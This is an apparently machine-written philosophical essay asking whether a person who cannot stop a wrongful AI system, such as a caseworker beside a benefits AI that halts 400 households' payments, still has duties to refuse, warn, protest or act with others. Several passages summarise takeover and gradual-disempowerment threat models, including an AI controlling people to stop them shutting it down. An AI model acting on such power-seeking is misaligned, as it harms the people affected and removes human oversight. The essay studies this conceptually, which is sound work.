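# Must a person act against a powerful AI they cannot harm?

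## What the question asks and what being powerless means

Moral and political philosophers have long asked what a person ought to do about a wrong she cannot stop. Their examples include clerks who work for unjust governments and victims whose attackers are far stronger than they are. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence. In this report, an objector is a person who believes an AI is acting wrongly and can neither stop nor damage it, such as someone who works beside the system but cannot switch it off. The question is whether an objector still has a moral duty to do something.

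Suppose Lena is one of 60 caseworkers in a benefits office. An AI system that the office does not control has begun to stop payments to 400 households, and Lena believes this is wrong. She cannot switch the system off, alter it or reverse its decisions. She can decline to countersign its letters, warn the households, report what is happening, join with colleagues, protest or resign. As far as she can tell, none of these steps would restart the payments if she acted alone, but it is harder to say what would happen if all 60 caseworkers took the same step. It is not her job to oversee the system, and a person with that job may have a greater duty to act.

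If Lena could restore the payments by pressing a button, and she was right about the households, few people would deny that she ought to press it. The dispute is about how much of that duty remains when she has no way to restore them.

### Why a person may be unable to harm an AI

"She can't hurt it" may describe several different situations. In the simplest, Lena lacks the means. She has no password to the servers, no key to the building that houses them and no authority over the people who run them. Other people do, so her powerlessness comes from her position, and a promotion or a court order could end it.

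A system may also run in many copies. Suppose Lena got into one machine and deleted the program there, while identical copies elsewhere went on processing the same 400 cases. Her deletion would not affect the cases. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a philosophical study of how AI systems might take power away from people, notes that it is unclear how to tell AI systems apart, and so how to count them. What look like many systems may be running instances of a single one. Depending on how we count, Lena may have destroyed a whole system or only a small part of one.

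Or the system may have no interests, in which case it cannot be harmed. According to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person is harmed in the usual legal sense only when she or someone else invades one of her interests. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes accounts that define harm as being worse off from accounts that define it as being badly off. Both seem to require a subject for whom things can go well or badly. If an AI system is not such a subject, a person can erase it without harming it, just as she can smash a parking meter without harming the meter, though she may well harm its owner.

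Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems are subjects of this kind. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, cite an argument by Cappelen and Dever that sufficiently sophisticated systems, including current language models, have beliefs, desires and intentions. Bales considers the opposing idea that a system has goals only if it can "give a damn", and that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. He gives this idea some weight but does not find it decisive, partly because engineers might one day build systems that do give a damn. Whether desires would be enough to give a system interests is a further question.

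These differences matter because stopping a system is not the same as harming it. An engineer with the right password could completely shut down a system that has no interests without harming anyone. A vandal who deleted one copy of a system that did have interests might harm that copy without changing any payment decision. So the fact that Lena cannot harm the AI tells us very little about what she can do for the households. The missing password and the surviving copies limit her power to help them, while the absence of interests mainly affects whether damaging the system would wrong it.

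### Hindering, and degrees of powerlessness

Hindering a system means making what it does slower, harder or less complete. Lena may be able to do that without harming or stopping anything. If she warns the households a week before the money runs out, and 30 of them find a loan or a lawyer in time, the AI will have carried out all its decisions but done less damage. Unsigned letters may also cause delay. None of this is certain to work, but Lena is in a different position from someone who can do nothing.

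The more an AI system depends on people, the more they can hinder it. Bales suggests that a system with its own goals might come to control people for two reasons. Their labour could be useful to it, and if left free they might shut it down or build a competitor. Neither reason applies to a system that can do all the work better itself and that people cannot threaten. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which a system is strong enough to exert power over people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be at risk from their interference. He leaves open whether this zone exists, because any system strong enough to overpower people might already no longer need them.

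Bales is writing about humanity as a whole, but the point also applies to an office. Lena's countersignature can delay letters only while the process includes it. If next year's version of the software posts them unsigned, her refusal to sign will not delay anything. People can lose influence in this way without a hostile machine. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in an abstract reproduced in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argue that people would lose influence mainly because machines become more competitive than humans in almost all social functions, including economic labour and decision-making. Cappelen and colleagues think it unclear whether even humanity acting together could deter AIs vastly more powerful than humans. Lena's situation is much milder. Someone can still turn her system off, and her own inability to do so is no evidence that 60 caseworkers or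 a parliament would also be unable to.

The word "powerless" can also mean several kinds of loss, which Bales separates. He first distinguishes power over others from power to do things. One party has power over another, roughly, to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Illegitimate power over someone always disadvantages that person, but a gain in power to do things need not disadvantage anyone. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, and her patients can also do more than before. So concluding that people are powerless because an AI is very powerful requires extra premises, for instance that the AI gained its power by taking resources people needed, or will use it to control them.

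Bales derives three forms of disempowerment from these notions. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. A basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit has power over them but doesn't dominate them. Power looks illegitimate when its holder could use it against the interests of those under it, or without responding to those interests. On some views this ability is enough, even if the holder never uses it. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which requires food, shelter and social connections. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the shape of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still live rather well, for example if humans kept most of the Earth's resources and AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy.

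In the benefits office these losses fall on different people. The households come closest to incapacitation, because the payments covered their rent and groceries. Lena keeps her salary and her ordinary life. If she signs letters she would otherwise have thrown away, the system, or whoever runs it, has power over her. If nobody has to answer to staff or claimants for how it works, that power begins to look like domination. She has also lost her say in how the office treats people, which resembles disenfranchisement on a very small scale. She still has what Bales, in a note, calls power-with, the ability to act with others for shared ends, and there are 59 other caseworkers she could act with. An objector with almost no influence over an AI can therefore still have a fair amount over what happens to the people it affects.

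### Duties, permissions and excuses

An act is permissible if it is not wrong to do it, and a duty if it is wrong not to do it. Philosophers traditionally sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) credits J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes" with showing that these categories were incomplete. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does something admirable that nobody could have demanded of him. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. If Lena resigned publicly and lost her pension over it, her resignation might be supererogatory. The entry also warns that praise is a poor guide to which acts are supererogatory, because people often earn praise for doing their duty when they were frightened. So even if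 we admire Lena for speaking up, she may have had a duty to do it.

A duty can also count in favour of an act and still be outweighed by other considerations. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British moral philosopher, called this a "prima facie duty", an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes as the most innovative element in his theory. Many philosophers now prefer the name "pro tanto duty". Lena plausibly has a pro tanto duty to help people who have lost their income, and another to do the job she agreed to do. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, distinguishes pro tanto duties from overall obligation, which is what a person ought to do once everything relevant is taken into account. "Lena must do something" could mean that she has a pro tanto duty to act or that she has an overall obligation to act. The first claim is much easier to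 defend, and someone who accepts it can still conclude that, overall, Lena may stay at her desk.

Suppose she stays at her desk and does nothing. She needs an excuse only if she had a duty to act, because otherwise she has done nothing wrong. If she did have that duty, she has failed in it, though it may be unfair to blame her. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, calls the usual account of such cases the Standard View. It holds that a person is fully excused when she did something wrong but is not at all culpable for it. In one of his examples, mobsters threaten to beat up Dudley, a grocer, unless he fires Ralph, an excellent worker, and hires one of their relatives. On the Standard View, it is wrong for Dudley to fire Ralph, but nobody should blame him.

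Bruno doubts that the distinction is so clear. He adds a second employee, Ollie, a mediocre worker from a fairly wealthy family. Ollie doesn't deserve to lose his job either, but he would suffer much less from losing it. It seems permissible for Dudley to fire Ollie under the threat, although it would have been wrong without it. The threat therefore changes what Dudley may do, as well as how much anyone may blame him.

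A defender of the Standard View can answer that threats sometimes justify and sometimes merely excuse. Bruno illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose the reason against firing Ralph weighs 40, the reason against firing Ollie weighs 20, and the threat weighs 30 in favor of giving in. Suppose too that duress fully excuses a wrong act if the reasons against it outweigh the threat by no more than 15. Firing Ollie scores 30 − 20 = 10, so the threat justifies it. Firing Ralph scores 30 − 40 = −10, which makes it wrong but fully excusable. If the mobsters had demanded that Dudley kill Ralph, the reasons against would outweigh the threat by far more than 15, and the excuse would fail. This answer is coherent, but it allows full excuses only in a narrow band of cases, and Bruno thinks other explanations may cover those cases, such as that most of us would have given in too and so have no standing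 to blame.

Suppose, similarly, that Lena's manager will dismiss her if she openly refuses to sign. If her only alternative is to sign and keep quiet, one might call that wrong but excusable. If she can instead sign and then tell the households how to appeal, that seems permissible, partly because of the threat. It is a separate dispute whether being unable to act works in the same way or removes the duty altogether, under the principle that "ought" implies "can".

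### What is right, and what is right on the evidence

Lena may be wrong about the AI. Suppose the 400 claims come from a fraud ring, and the system has detected a pattern in them that no caseworker could see. Should she warn the households?

Zimmerman sets out three views of what a person ought to do, which differ in cases like this. On the Objective View, she ought to do what is in fact best. On the Subjective View, she ought to do what she believes is best, and on the Prospective View, what is probably best given the evidence available to her. His example is a doctor, Jill, who must choose a drug for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence points to C. Zimmerman rejects the answer that she ought to give A in one sense of "ought", B in another and C in a third, because she can give only one drug and wants to know which. On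 the Objective View, Lena's warning is wrong, assuming that nobody should tip off a fraud ring. On the Subjective View, she ought to give the warning if she believes it is the best thing she can do. On the Prospective View, the answer depends on the evidence in the files.

Another version of the story, devised by Frank Jackson and retold by Bruno, has turned many philosophers against the Objective View. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Surely she should give A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three. Some critics reply that a conscientious doctor may sometimes knowingly do what is objectively wrong, which is a strange claim but not an absurd one.

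Jackson's case is also a problem for the phrase "probably best", read literally, because drug A has no chance of being best. Zimmerman calls his own first formulation of the view extremely rough. Jill needs evidence about how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Lena's nearest equivalent to drug A may be to ask for a formal review, which would help the households less than a warning if she is right but do less damage if she is wrong. She has to choose with what she knows now, so it makes most sense to ask what her duty is given her evidence. Whether the AI was in fact acting wrongly is a separate question, and she may never learn the answer.

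### Five answers

Philosophical arguments point to five different answers to Lena's question.

- She has no duty to act, because nothing she can do would prevent the wrong.
- She must refuse to take part, withholding her own work, approval and assistance even if the payments stop anyway.
- She should protest, because a wrong calls for someone to express rejection of it whether or not that changes anything.
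- Her duty is to act with others, who may be able to do together what she cannot do alone.
- She should hold back, because the AI may be right and she may be the one who is wrong.

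## The view that a person who cannot stop the AI has no duty to act

Someone who tells Lena that she need not do anything probably has an argument like this in mind.

1. A person has a duty to do something only if she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it.
2. Lena does not have both the ability and the opportunity to stop the AI.
3. So Lena has no duty to stop the AI.

The argument is valid, and the second step looks true of Lena's office. The first step is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Philosophers usually associate it with Kant, although there was already a Roman legal maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

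The conclusion covers only a duty to stop the AI. To show that Lena has no duty to do anything for the 400 households, we would also have to assume that stopping the AI is the only thing she could have had a duty to do for them. That assumption is much harder to defend than the principle.

### Why "ought" might imply "can"

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version of the principle on which a person has a duty at a given time only if she has both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it at that time. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation that allows her to use them. A chess player may have the ability to beat a man but no opportunity, because he refuses to play her. Lena may know how to release a payment but have no opportunity to do it, because she has no password.

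On this definition, a person can do something even if she will probably fail, even if she doesn't realise that she can do it, and even if it would kill her. Someone who "can't" bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet can still do it. So the principle does not help Lena if she says that she can't resign because she has a mortgage. The mortgage may outweigh a duty to resign or excuse her for not resigning, but she is still able to resign.

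Vranas's argument has three premises. If a person has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it. If she has a reason to do it, it is one of her potential actions. If it is one of her potential actions, she has the ability and opportunity to do it. By this argument, Lena has no obligation to restore the payments. She lacks the opportunity to restore them, so doing so is not one of her potential actions, and she therefore has no reason to do it.

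The first premise is fairly safe, since it is hard to see what a duty would be if it gave nobody a reason to do anything. The third is true by definition. Vranas admits that the second is open to dispute. He supports it partly by arguing against theories of reasons that ignore ability. If we had a reason to do whatever would be good for us, whether or not we could do it, a person under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. He takes this to be plainly false.

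Critics have looked for duties that people cannot fulfil. For example, smokers ought to stop, but many seem unable to. Vranas replies that nicotine addicts regularly refrain when the rules are strict, as on aeroplanes, so stopping is extremely hard for them but not impossible. Another example is an imaginary pyromaniac whose body makes her light fires whenever she smells a certain perfume. Vranas suggests that during her fits she is more like a malfunctioning robot than a person failing in her duty.

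Feelings are another difficulty. We may tell a man that he ought to feel grateful to the woman who saved his daughter's life, even if he hates her and cannot feel grateful on demand. On Vranas's account, we may mean that he ought to thank her and work on his feelings over time, both of which he can do. Or we may mean only that gratitude would be fitting, not that he has a duty to do anything. People use "ought" in this looser sense when they say that everyone ought to be happy.

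The looser uses may explain some evidence that seems to count against the principle. Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments and found that people repeatedly attributed moral obligations to someone who could not fulfil them. This is a problem for anyone who defends the principle only by appeal to how people ordinarily talk. It is less of a problem for Vranas, who argues from the connection between duties, reasons and actions, and can say that some of these judgments were about blame or about what would be best. Many philosophers are still cautious about the principle, but according to *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?* (2004), they rarely reject it altogether. They more often object that the arguments for it establish only a fairly weak version.

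A weak version of the principle that "ought" implies "can" may be enough here. Bradley (2024) argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" shifts with the conversation, much as Michael Jordan is tall for a man but not for a basketball player. When we use the word to express an ideal, it does not imply "can". If sharks keep a swimmer from reaching a drowning man, she can truly say that she ought to save him but can't. When we use the word to decide what to do, it does imply "can", because there is no point in deliberating about something we cannot do. Lena wants to know what to do, so Bradley would accept the principle for her question, even though he thinks it is false in many contexts.

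### What the conclusion leaves in place

The argument therefore seems to show that Lena has no duty to stop the AI, but she may still have a duty to do something else. A person who cannot lift a truck may have a duty to call an ambulance for the man underneath it, and there are likewise several things Lena can do.

She can decline to countersign a letter for as long as the software sends letters to her desk. She can warn households, though perhaps not all 400 of them. If she has time to telephone only 50 before the rent is due, she has no duty to telephone all 400, but she may well have a duty to telephone the 50. She can report what is happening only if there is somebody to report it to. If the complaints office has closed, she has the ability to complain but no opportunity. She can't join a refusal that nobody else will take part in, but she can ask her colleagues to refuse with her. She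 can protest, though she can't make anyone listen. She can also resign by writing one sentence, whatever the consequences for her.

Being able to do something is necessary for having a duty to do it, but not sufficient. Lena can sing in the corridor, for example, but she has no duty to. The principle leaves room for a duty to refuse, warn or resign, but we need further arguments to show that she has one.

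A defender of the no-duty view might reply that Lena's smaller duties depended on her duty to stop the AI. Suppose a man ought to buy a train ticket only because he has promised to attend a meeting in York. If a landslide closes the line and there is no other way to get there, he can still buy the ticket, but he no longer has a duty to. Perhaps Lena's smaller duties disappear in the same way once she cannot stop the AI.

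This reply works for some of Lena's options. If the only point of a report is to get the payments restored, and nobody who reads it has the power or the will to restore them, she has no more reason to send it than the man has to buy his ticket. But a warning gives families time to prepare, even if the AI never changes its decision. Refusing to sign may also have a purpose, if her reason is that she should not contribute to a wrong. Protest is harder to classify, because it is disputed whether protest needs a prospect of success. Some philosophers accept a similar success condition for self-defence, on which harming an attacker is justified only if it averts the attack or has a reasonable chance of doing so.

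The no-duty view is right about acts whose only value would be in helping to stop the AI, if they really cannot help. But Lena may still have a duty to do something else.

### Is there a duty to try?

Perhaps Lena has a duty to try to stop the AI, even though she has no duty to succeed. Hughes (2014), in *Responsive Government and Duties of Conscience*, argues similarly about citizens and unjust laws. His example is a tax system that pays for important public services but distributes the benefits unfairly. A citizen who ignores the system fails to support its valuable purpose, while one who willingly complies takes part in an injustice, so each breaches a pro tanto duty. A citizen can avoid both breaches by genuinely trying to change the system, because she then takes part with the aim of making it just. Hughes concludes that she has a pro tanto duty to try.

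Lena may face much the same problem with an AI system in a benefits office, even though the system is not a law. Suppose the office also pays 9,000 households correctly. If she stops working altogether, she may let those households down, but if she carries on as though nothing were wrong, she willingly takes part in what is happening to the other 400. She responds to both groups if she does her job while pressing for the 400 cases to be reopened.

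However, Hughes thinks that a genuine attempt requires a realistic hope of success. Nobody can try to fly by flapping her arms. In the same way, he argues, a person who complains to a regime that she knows will never listen has protested but has not tried to change anything, even if she loses her job or her freedom for it. The odds can be worse than even, but they must not be vanishingly small, and he says that no precise figure can be given. He also counts a single person's advocacy as an attempt if it could become part of a collective effort with a significant chance of success, which may matter a good deal to someone with 59 colleagues.

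Hughes says that if there is no realistic hope, some citizens will be unable to fulfil their duty to try. On Vranas's principle, a person who is unable to try has no duty to try. Even so, Lena would still have a duty to support the office's good work and a duty not to take part willingly in its wrongs. She can fulfil either one, so the principle does not remove them, but she may be unable to fulfil both. She therefore faces a worse choice when there is no hope, and part of the fault lies with whoever put her in that position. Hughes argues that governments have a duty to keep the political process responsive so that citizens are not forced to breach one duty or another.

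Philosophers disagree about whether we can try to do what we believe to be impossible. McGinn, in *Trying*, thinks we can't. Someone who believes she cannot jump to the moon may try to jump some of the way, or pretend to try to get there, but she cannot try to get there. Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, argues that to say someone tried to do a thing is just to say that she did something with the intention of doing that thing. On this account, Lena can try to stop the AI only if she can intend to stop it, so the question becomes whether people can intend what they believe to be impossible.

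Ordinary cases differ on whether a person can try to do what they believe they cannot. If a driver is convinced that his battery is dead but turns the key anyway, it seems natural to say that he tried to start the car. It wouldn't seem natural to say that a woman flapping her arms in a field is trying to fly, unless she believes that flapping might work. One explanation is that the driver's belief leaves some room for doubt, since cars do start when people turn the key and he may be wrong about the battery.

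Objectors are often sure that they will fail without knowing that they cannot succeed. Suppose Lena thinks that a letter to the ombudsman has a one in 20 chance of getting the payments restored. She believes that it will fail, and she is probably right. But she can still try, and the attempt is worth a good deal because it takes only an afternoon and a one in 20 chance of helping 400 households has the same expected benefit as helping 20 of them for certain. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected benefit would be a tiny fraction of one household, and Hughes would presumably no longer call the letter an attempt.

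Lena might also be mistaken about the second step of the argument, which concerns what she can actually do. Her conviction that she is powerless does not make it true. If she has never asked whether the ombudsman can reverse the system's decisions, she has little basis for that conviction. She ought to ask, if it takes only a telephone call.

But if Lena makes no inquiries, she cannot excuse herself by pointing out afterwards that the ombudsman could never have helped. Vranas discusses a similar case, in which you have every reason to believe that you can prevent a train collision by pressing a button at midnight, and you inexcusably forget. The trains collide, and it turns out that the button was broken all along. On his view, you never had an objective obligation to press it, but you are still to blame for not pressing it. If a person's duty depends instead on her evidence, then you ought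 to have pressed it.

A duty to try does not require a person to pretend to try. If Lena has good evidence that nobody reads the complaints inbox, she can't fulfil the duty by writing to it just so she can later say she complained. She would do better to attempt something smaller, such as getting three of the 400 cases reopened.

### Giving up the means of control

Lena may be partly responsible for being unable to restore the payments. Suppose two years ago any caseworker could release a stopped payment by hand. The releases meant a lot of overtime, so the staff agreed to give up this power, and Lena signed the agreement. Can she now say she has no duty to restore the payments because she can't?

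Vranas begins his paper with a student who makes a similar argument to a professor. It is 8:57, the student's paper is due at 9:00, and the student went to the movies the night before instead of writing it. The student says that since "ought" implies "can", there is no longer any obligation to hand it in. The professor objects that this would let people escape their obligations by making themselves unable to fulfil them.

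Vranas agrees with the student that the obligation has gone, but thinks the student is still to blame. He gives the example of a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9:00 but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. Once he is in the air, he has no duty to be in Boston at 9:00, because he can't be. But he did wrong by boarding, because at 8:30 he still had a duty to be at the wedding, and so a duty not to do anything that would make him miss it. He would be to blame for boarding even if the woman cancelled the wedding a minute later. He also acquires new duties that he can fulfil, starting with a duty to apologise.

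Everyone should agree that the original duty ends at some point, since at 9:01 nobody can have a duty to do something by 9:00. The dispute is about when it ends. Vranas supports his answer with a case about a rare book. You promised to return it to a friend by 9:00, but you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you have a chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit her nearly as well. You ought to buy it and give it to her. If your original duty were still in force, you would owe her two copies by 9:00. You don't, so the first duty must already have expired.

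Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, thinks that a duty can survive the loss of the ability to fulfil it. At 1:00 Savanna promises to meet Emma for dinner at 6:00. She then goes to a film that ends at 5:30, at a cinema an hour's drive from the restaurant. Emma has not released her from the promise, and no weightier duty has overridden it. Bassford sees no reason why her overall obligation should vanish just because she went to the cinema, so he prefers the principle that "ought" implies "can or could have". Savanna could have kept her promise when she made it, so at 5:30 she still ought to be at the restaurant at 6:00. He says the same of a debtor who is robbed on his way to the bank, although the debtor is probably not to blame.

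Whether this rival principle is harder on Lena depends on when her duty began. Bassford considers whether a person could have fulfilled a duty when she first acquired it. Lena signed away the manual release two years ago, and the AI stopped the 400 payments recently. If her duty to restore these payments began when they stopped, she could not have fulfilled it even then, so she has no overall obligation to restore them on Bassford's principle either. He discusses a woman who deliberately leaves her wallet at home and then orders a coffee. She could not have paid at any time after ordering, and he concludes that her duty to pay is only prima facie, or pro tanto.

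The two principles give different answers if Lena gave up her power after the wrong had started. Suppose the AI stops the payments on a Monday, the rent is due on Friday, and Lena can release the money by hand until she surrenders her access on Wednesday. On Thursday, according to Bassford, she still ought to release the money by Friday. According to Vranas, that duty expired on Wednesday, and she did wrong by giving up her access.

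Lena should probably do the same things on Thursday whether or not Bassford is right. Nobody could usefully advise her to release the money. Both philosophers can say that she failed the households and that she ought to tell them what happened, help them appeal and press for the return of the manual release. Bradley explains why each of them sounds right. He holds that "ought" implies "can" when we are deciding what to do, and also when we are assigning blame, unless the person is to blame for her own inability. On his view, the households can truly say on Thursday that Lena ought to release their money, and Lena can truly say that this is no longer among the things she ought to consider doing.

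The earlier act was wrong only if Lena could have foreseen the trouble. Bradley relies on the principle that we are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of our actions. The manual release was presumably there because of wrongful stops, so the staff can hardly claim that nobody could have predicted one. But people often give up control in smaller steps that each look harmless. A manager shortens the review period one year, and a supplier removes a rarely used screen the next. If the loss of control is gradual, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect, there may be no single act that anyone should have known was wrong. On Vranas's account, people could then become unable to stop a serious wrong even though nobody breached a duty along the way.

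This gives objectors a reason to keep the powers they still have. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, notes that both obligations and abilities are relative to times, and Lena can do things today that she may be unable to do next year. The software's letters now need her countersignature. If her managers ask the staff to approve a version that posts letters unsigned, she can object, and she already has good reason to think that some of those letters will be wrong. If she agrees because signing is tedious, she will have no duty next year to hold the letters back, but she may well have done wrong by agreeing.

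## The view that a powerless person must still refuse to take part

Lena cannot restore the payments, but that doesn't explain why she would sign the letters that stop them. Signing is her own act, and some philosophers would say she has a duty not to do it.

The best-known defence of this view is *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), an essay by Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany. Arendt writes about Germans who took no part in public life under Hitler but did not rebel either. After the war, civil servants who had kept their posts called these people irresponsible. They said they had at least prevented worse things by staying on, while the others had thought only of their own souls.

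Arendt agrees with part of the no-duty view. She writes that complete powerlessness is "a valid excuse", because nobody can take political responsibility without at least a little political power. But the excuse covers only what she calls responsibility for the world. A railway clerk in 1942 who had no means of stopping the deportations would still be responsible for the timetables he drew up, though not for failing to stop the trains. Strictly speaking, her reasoning suggests that he needs no excuse for that failure, because he never had a duty to stop them, and Vranas would agree.

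The people who refused did not expect to change anything. According to Arendt, they asked whether they could live in peace with themselves after doing certain things, and they refused to murder because they did not want to live with themselves as murderers. A refusal with this purpose succeeds as soon as the person refuses, whatever the regime does next.

But some people can live with almost anything. Arendt reports that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, was troubled in his conscience by cruelty but not by murder. So peace of mind cannot be what makes an act right. Her test works better as an account of how some Germans recognised a wrong that the law and their neighbours approved of. Lena's main reason to refuse is that 400 households are losing their income, and her discomfort about signing shows at most that she has noticed this harm.

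Those Germans also gave up more than Lena would have to. Arendt argues that under totalitarian rule, even welfare services and sports required people to accept the regime's principles, so only those who left public life entirely could stay out of its crimes. Lena's benefits office has only one faulty system, so she can refuse to countersign the 400 letters and still help to pay the 9,000 households that the office treats correctly.

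### Why Arendt treats obedience as support

At the trials after the war, defendants said that they had obeyed their superiors and the law, as every organisation requires. Arendt replies that "obedience" is the wrong word for what adults do in politics. A small child or a slave who refuses to cooperate becomes helpless, but when officials refuse to cooperate with a ruler, the ruler becomes helpless. Officials who are said to obey a ruler are therefore supporting him, and Arendt would ask them "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?"

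People who lack the weapons, allies or chance of survival that a rebel needs can still withdraw their support from a regime. An official can do this by avoiding posts that require supporting it. Arendt adds that withdrawal would be effective against the regime if enough people did it, even without a rebellion. But the Germans she admires had a reason to refuse whether or not anyone joined them.

One might object that people often simply obey. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most of his volunteers would give an innocent person what they believed were strong electric shocks when a scientist told them to. He thought this confirmed Arendt's account of Eichmann. Johannes Lang, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014), suggests that Milgram misunderstood her. On Lang's reading, by submitting to an authority a person recognises its right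 to give orders, and must answer for doing so. Lang also sees a tension in Arendt's thought, because she insists that people are free while admitting how readily they yield.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "support" to mean both approving of the AI's decisions and helping to carry them out. If Lena signs because her manager has threatened to dismiss her, she helps to carry out the decisions without approving of them. Arendt's argument relies only on "support" in the sense of helping. The threat may still justify or excuse signing, depending on how much Lena would risk by refusing.

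### Guilt for doing nothing

Refusing to take part may not be enough. In *The Question of German Guilt* (1946), Karl Jaspers, a philosopher who had taught Arendt and lived in Germany throughout the Nazi years, distinguished criminal, political, moral and metaphysical guilt. He thought that a person could incur moral or metaphysical guilt by doing nothing. Sánchez Muñoz (2009), in *Political Responsibility in the Construction of the Public Realm*, notes that he and Arendt both reject the idea that a whole people can share criminal or moral guilt.

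Jaspers accepted that powerlessness excuses people morally, and he did not think that morality requires anyone to die merely as a gesture. But even people who could not resist could usually do something, such as shelter someone or make a wrong slightly less bad, though often at some risk. He held that a person who was too frightened to do so bears moral guilt. By this standard, Lena would not have done enough if she refused to sign but never telephoned the 50 households she had time to warn. This is compatible with the principle that "ought" implies "can", because Jaspers blamed people only for not doing what they could have done.

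Metaphysical guilt is harder to reconcile with that principle. Jaspers had in mind Germans who stayed alive while the regime took their Jewish neighbours away, and who reasoned that their own deaths would have helped nobody. He found this reasoning logical but weak, and thought they carried a guilt that only God could judge. If guilt means breaching a duty, it is hard to see which duty they breached. Perhaps Jaspers was describing a feeling that is fitting for a survivor, much as gratitude can be fitting for someone who has no duty to feel it.

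Arendt would probably resist even that. She thought that people who have done nothing in particular are wrong to feel guilty, just as guilty people are wrong to feel innocent, and that Germans who had done nothing but loudly confessed their guilt had helped the real criminals hide among them. Sánchez Muñoz, drawing on Arendt, argues instead that we have a duty to prevent evil and are responsible even for what we could not prevent. This is hard to reconcile with Arendt's remark about powerlessness, unless Sánchez Muñoz means the political responsibility that citizens share for what their country does in their name. Lena might share that kind of responsibility with every other voter, but it would not show that she in particular had done something wrong.

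### What the greengrocer's sign does

Václav Havel, a Czech playwright and dissident, is more hopeful about what one refusal can achieve. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), he describes a greengrocer under communist rule who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer has probably never thought about the slogan. He displays the sign because headquarters sent it, everyone else has one up, and he could get into trouble if he didn't. It shows his superiors and any informers that he does what they expect and wants to be left in peace. The lofty wording also spares him some embarrassment, because he would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient.

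Hardly anyone reads the greengrocer's slogan. A woman who stops to see whether he has tomatoes will not notice it, and she may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour earlier. But slogans hang on lampposts and noticeboards all over town, and together they remind people what they must do to stay out of trouble. By displaying his slogan, the greengrocer makes it a little harder for the woman not to display hers, and she does the same to him. Havel concludes that both are victims of the system and also its instruments. He thinks they are less to blame than the prime minister, who has far more power and is much more deeply involved, but he does not wholly absolve them.

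Then one day the greengrocer stops putting up the sign. He no longer votes in elections that he knows are a farce, and he says what he thinks at meetings and openly sides with people he believes are in the right. He loses his job as manager and goes to work in the warehouse for less pay. He won't get his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into higher education. Most of the people who punish him have nothing against him. They do it because they are afraid of what will happen to them if they refuse, just as he was when he put up the sign.

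Havel argues that a government goes to such trouble over a greengrocer because the system works only if everyone pretends to accept it. A man who stops pretending shows his neighbours that it was a pretence and that they could stop too, so he is dangerous even though he has no physical power. Havel may exaggerate the effect of a single refusal. Communist rule in Czechoslovakia lasted another 11 years and ended after mass demonstrations and a general strike, so the greengrocer was a threat mainly because others might follow him.

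Lena's countersignature may be a sign of the same sort. Suppose the software sends her 80 letters an hour, which gives her 45 seconds for each. She cannot check a file in that time, so her signature doesn't make the decisions more accurate, but it lets the office tell households and courts that a caseworker approved every letter. If she stops signing, the software can still calculate payments, but her managers can no longer make it look as if somebody checked her cases. An institution may need people to keep up that appearance long after it has stopped needing their labour.

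### Rulers who need people, and machines that may not

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, made the idea common to Arendt and Havel into a general theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). According to Sharp, rulers have no power of their own. They get it from sources such as taxes, labour, administrators' skills and the willingness of police to enforce orders, all of which depend on many people's cooperation. If enough people stop cooperating, and keep refusing when punished, the ruler gradually loses power. Sharp thought that obedience is voluntary even under threat, because a person can choose to take the punishment.

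On this theory, the people who suffer most from a wrong may be the least able to resist it. The 400 households do nothing that the benefits office needs, so they have nothing to withhold. Lena and her colleagues can withhold work the office needs, which is a reason to think that they in particular have a duty to refuse.

But if refusal works because rulers need people, it should stop working on a ruler who doesn't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could let institutions do without people. In their view, states and economies have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people's labour, taxes and participation. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse orders. AI systems that stay under their owners' control would not refuse out of personal conviction. If people refused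 on moral grounds to work in a harmful industry, it could use AI workers instead. They compare this to the history of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so can listen to them less.

Arendt wrote that no man, however strong, can accomplish anything without the help of others. A man with enough capable machines might not need that help. Adults who refused to help him would then be in the position Arendt reserves for children, who become helpless when they refuse.

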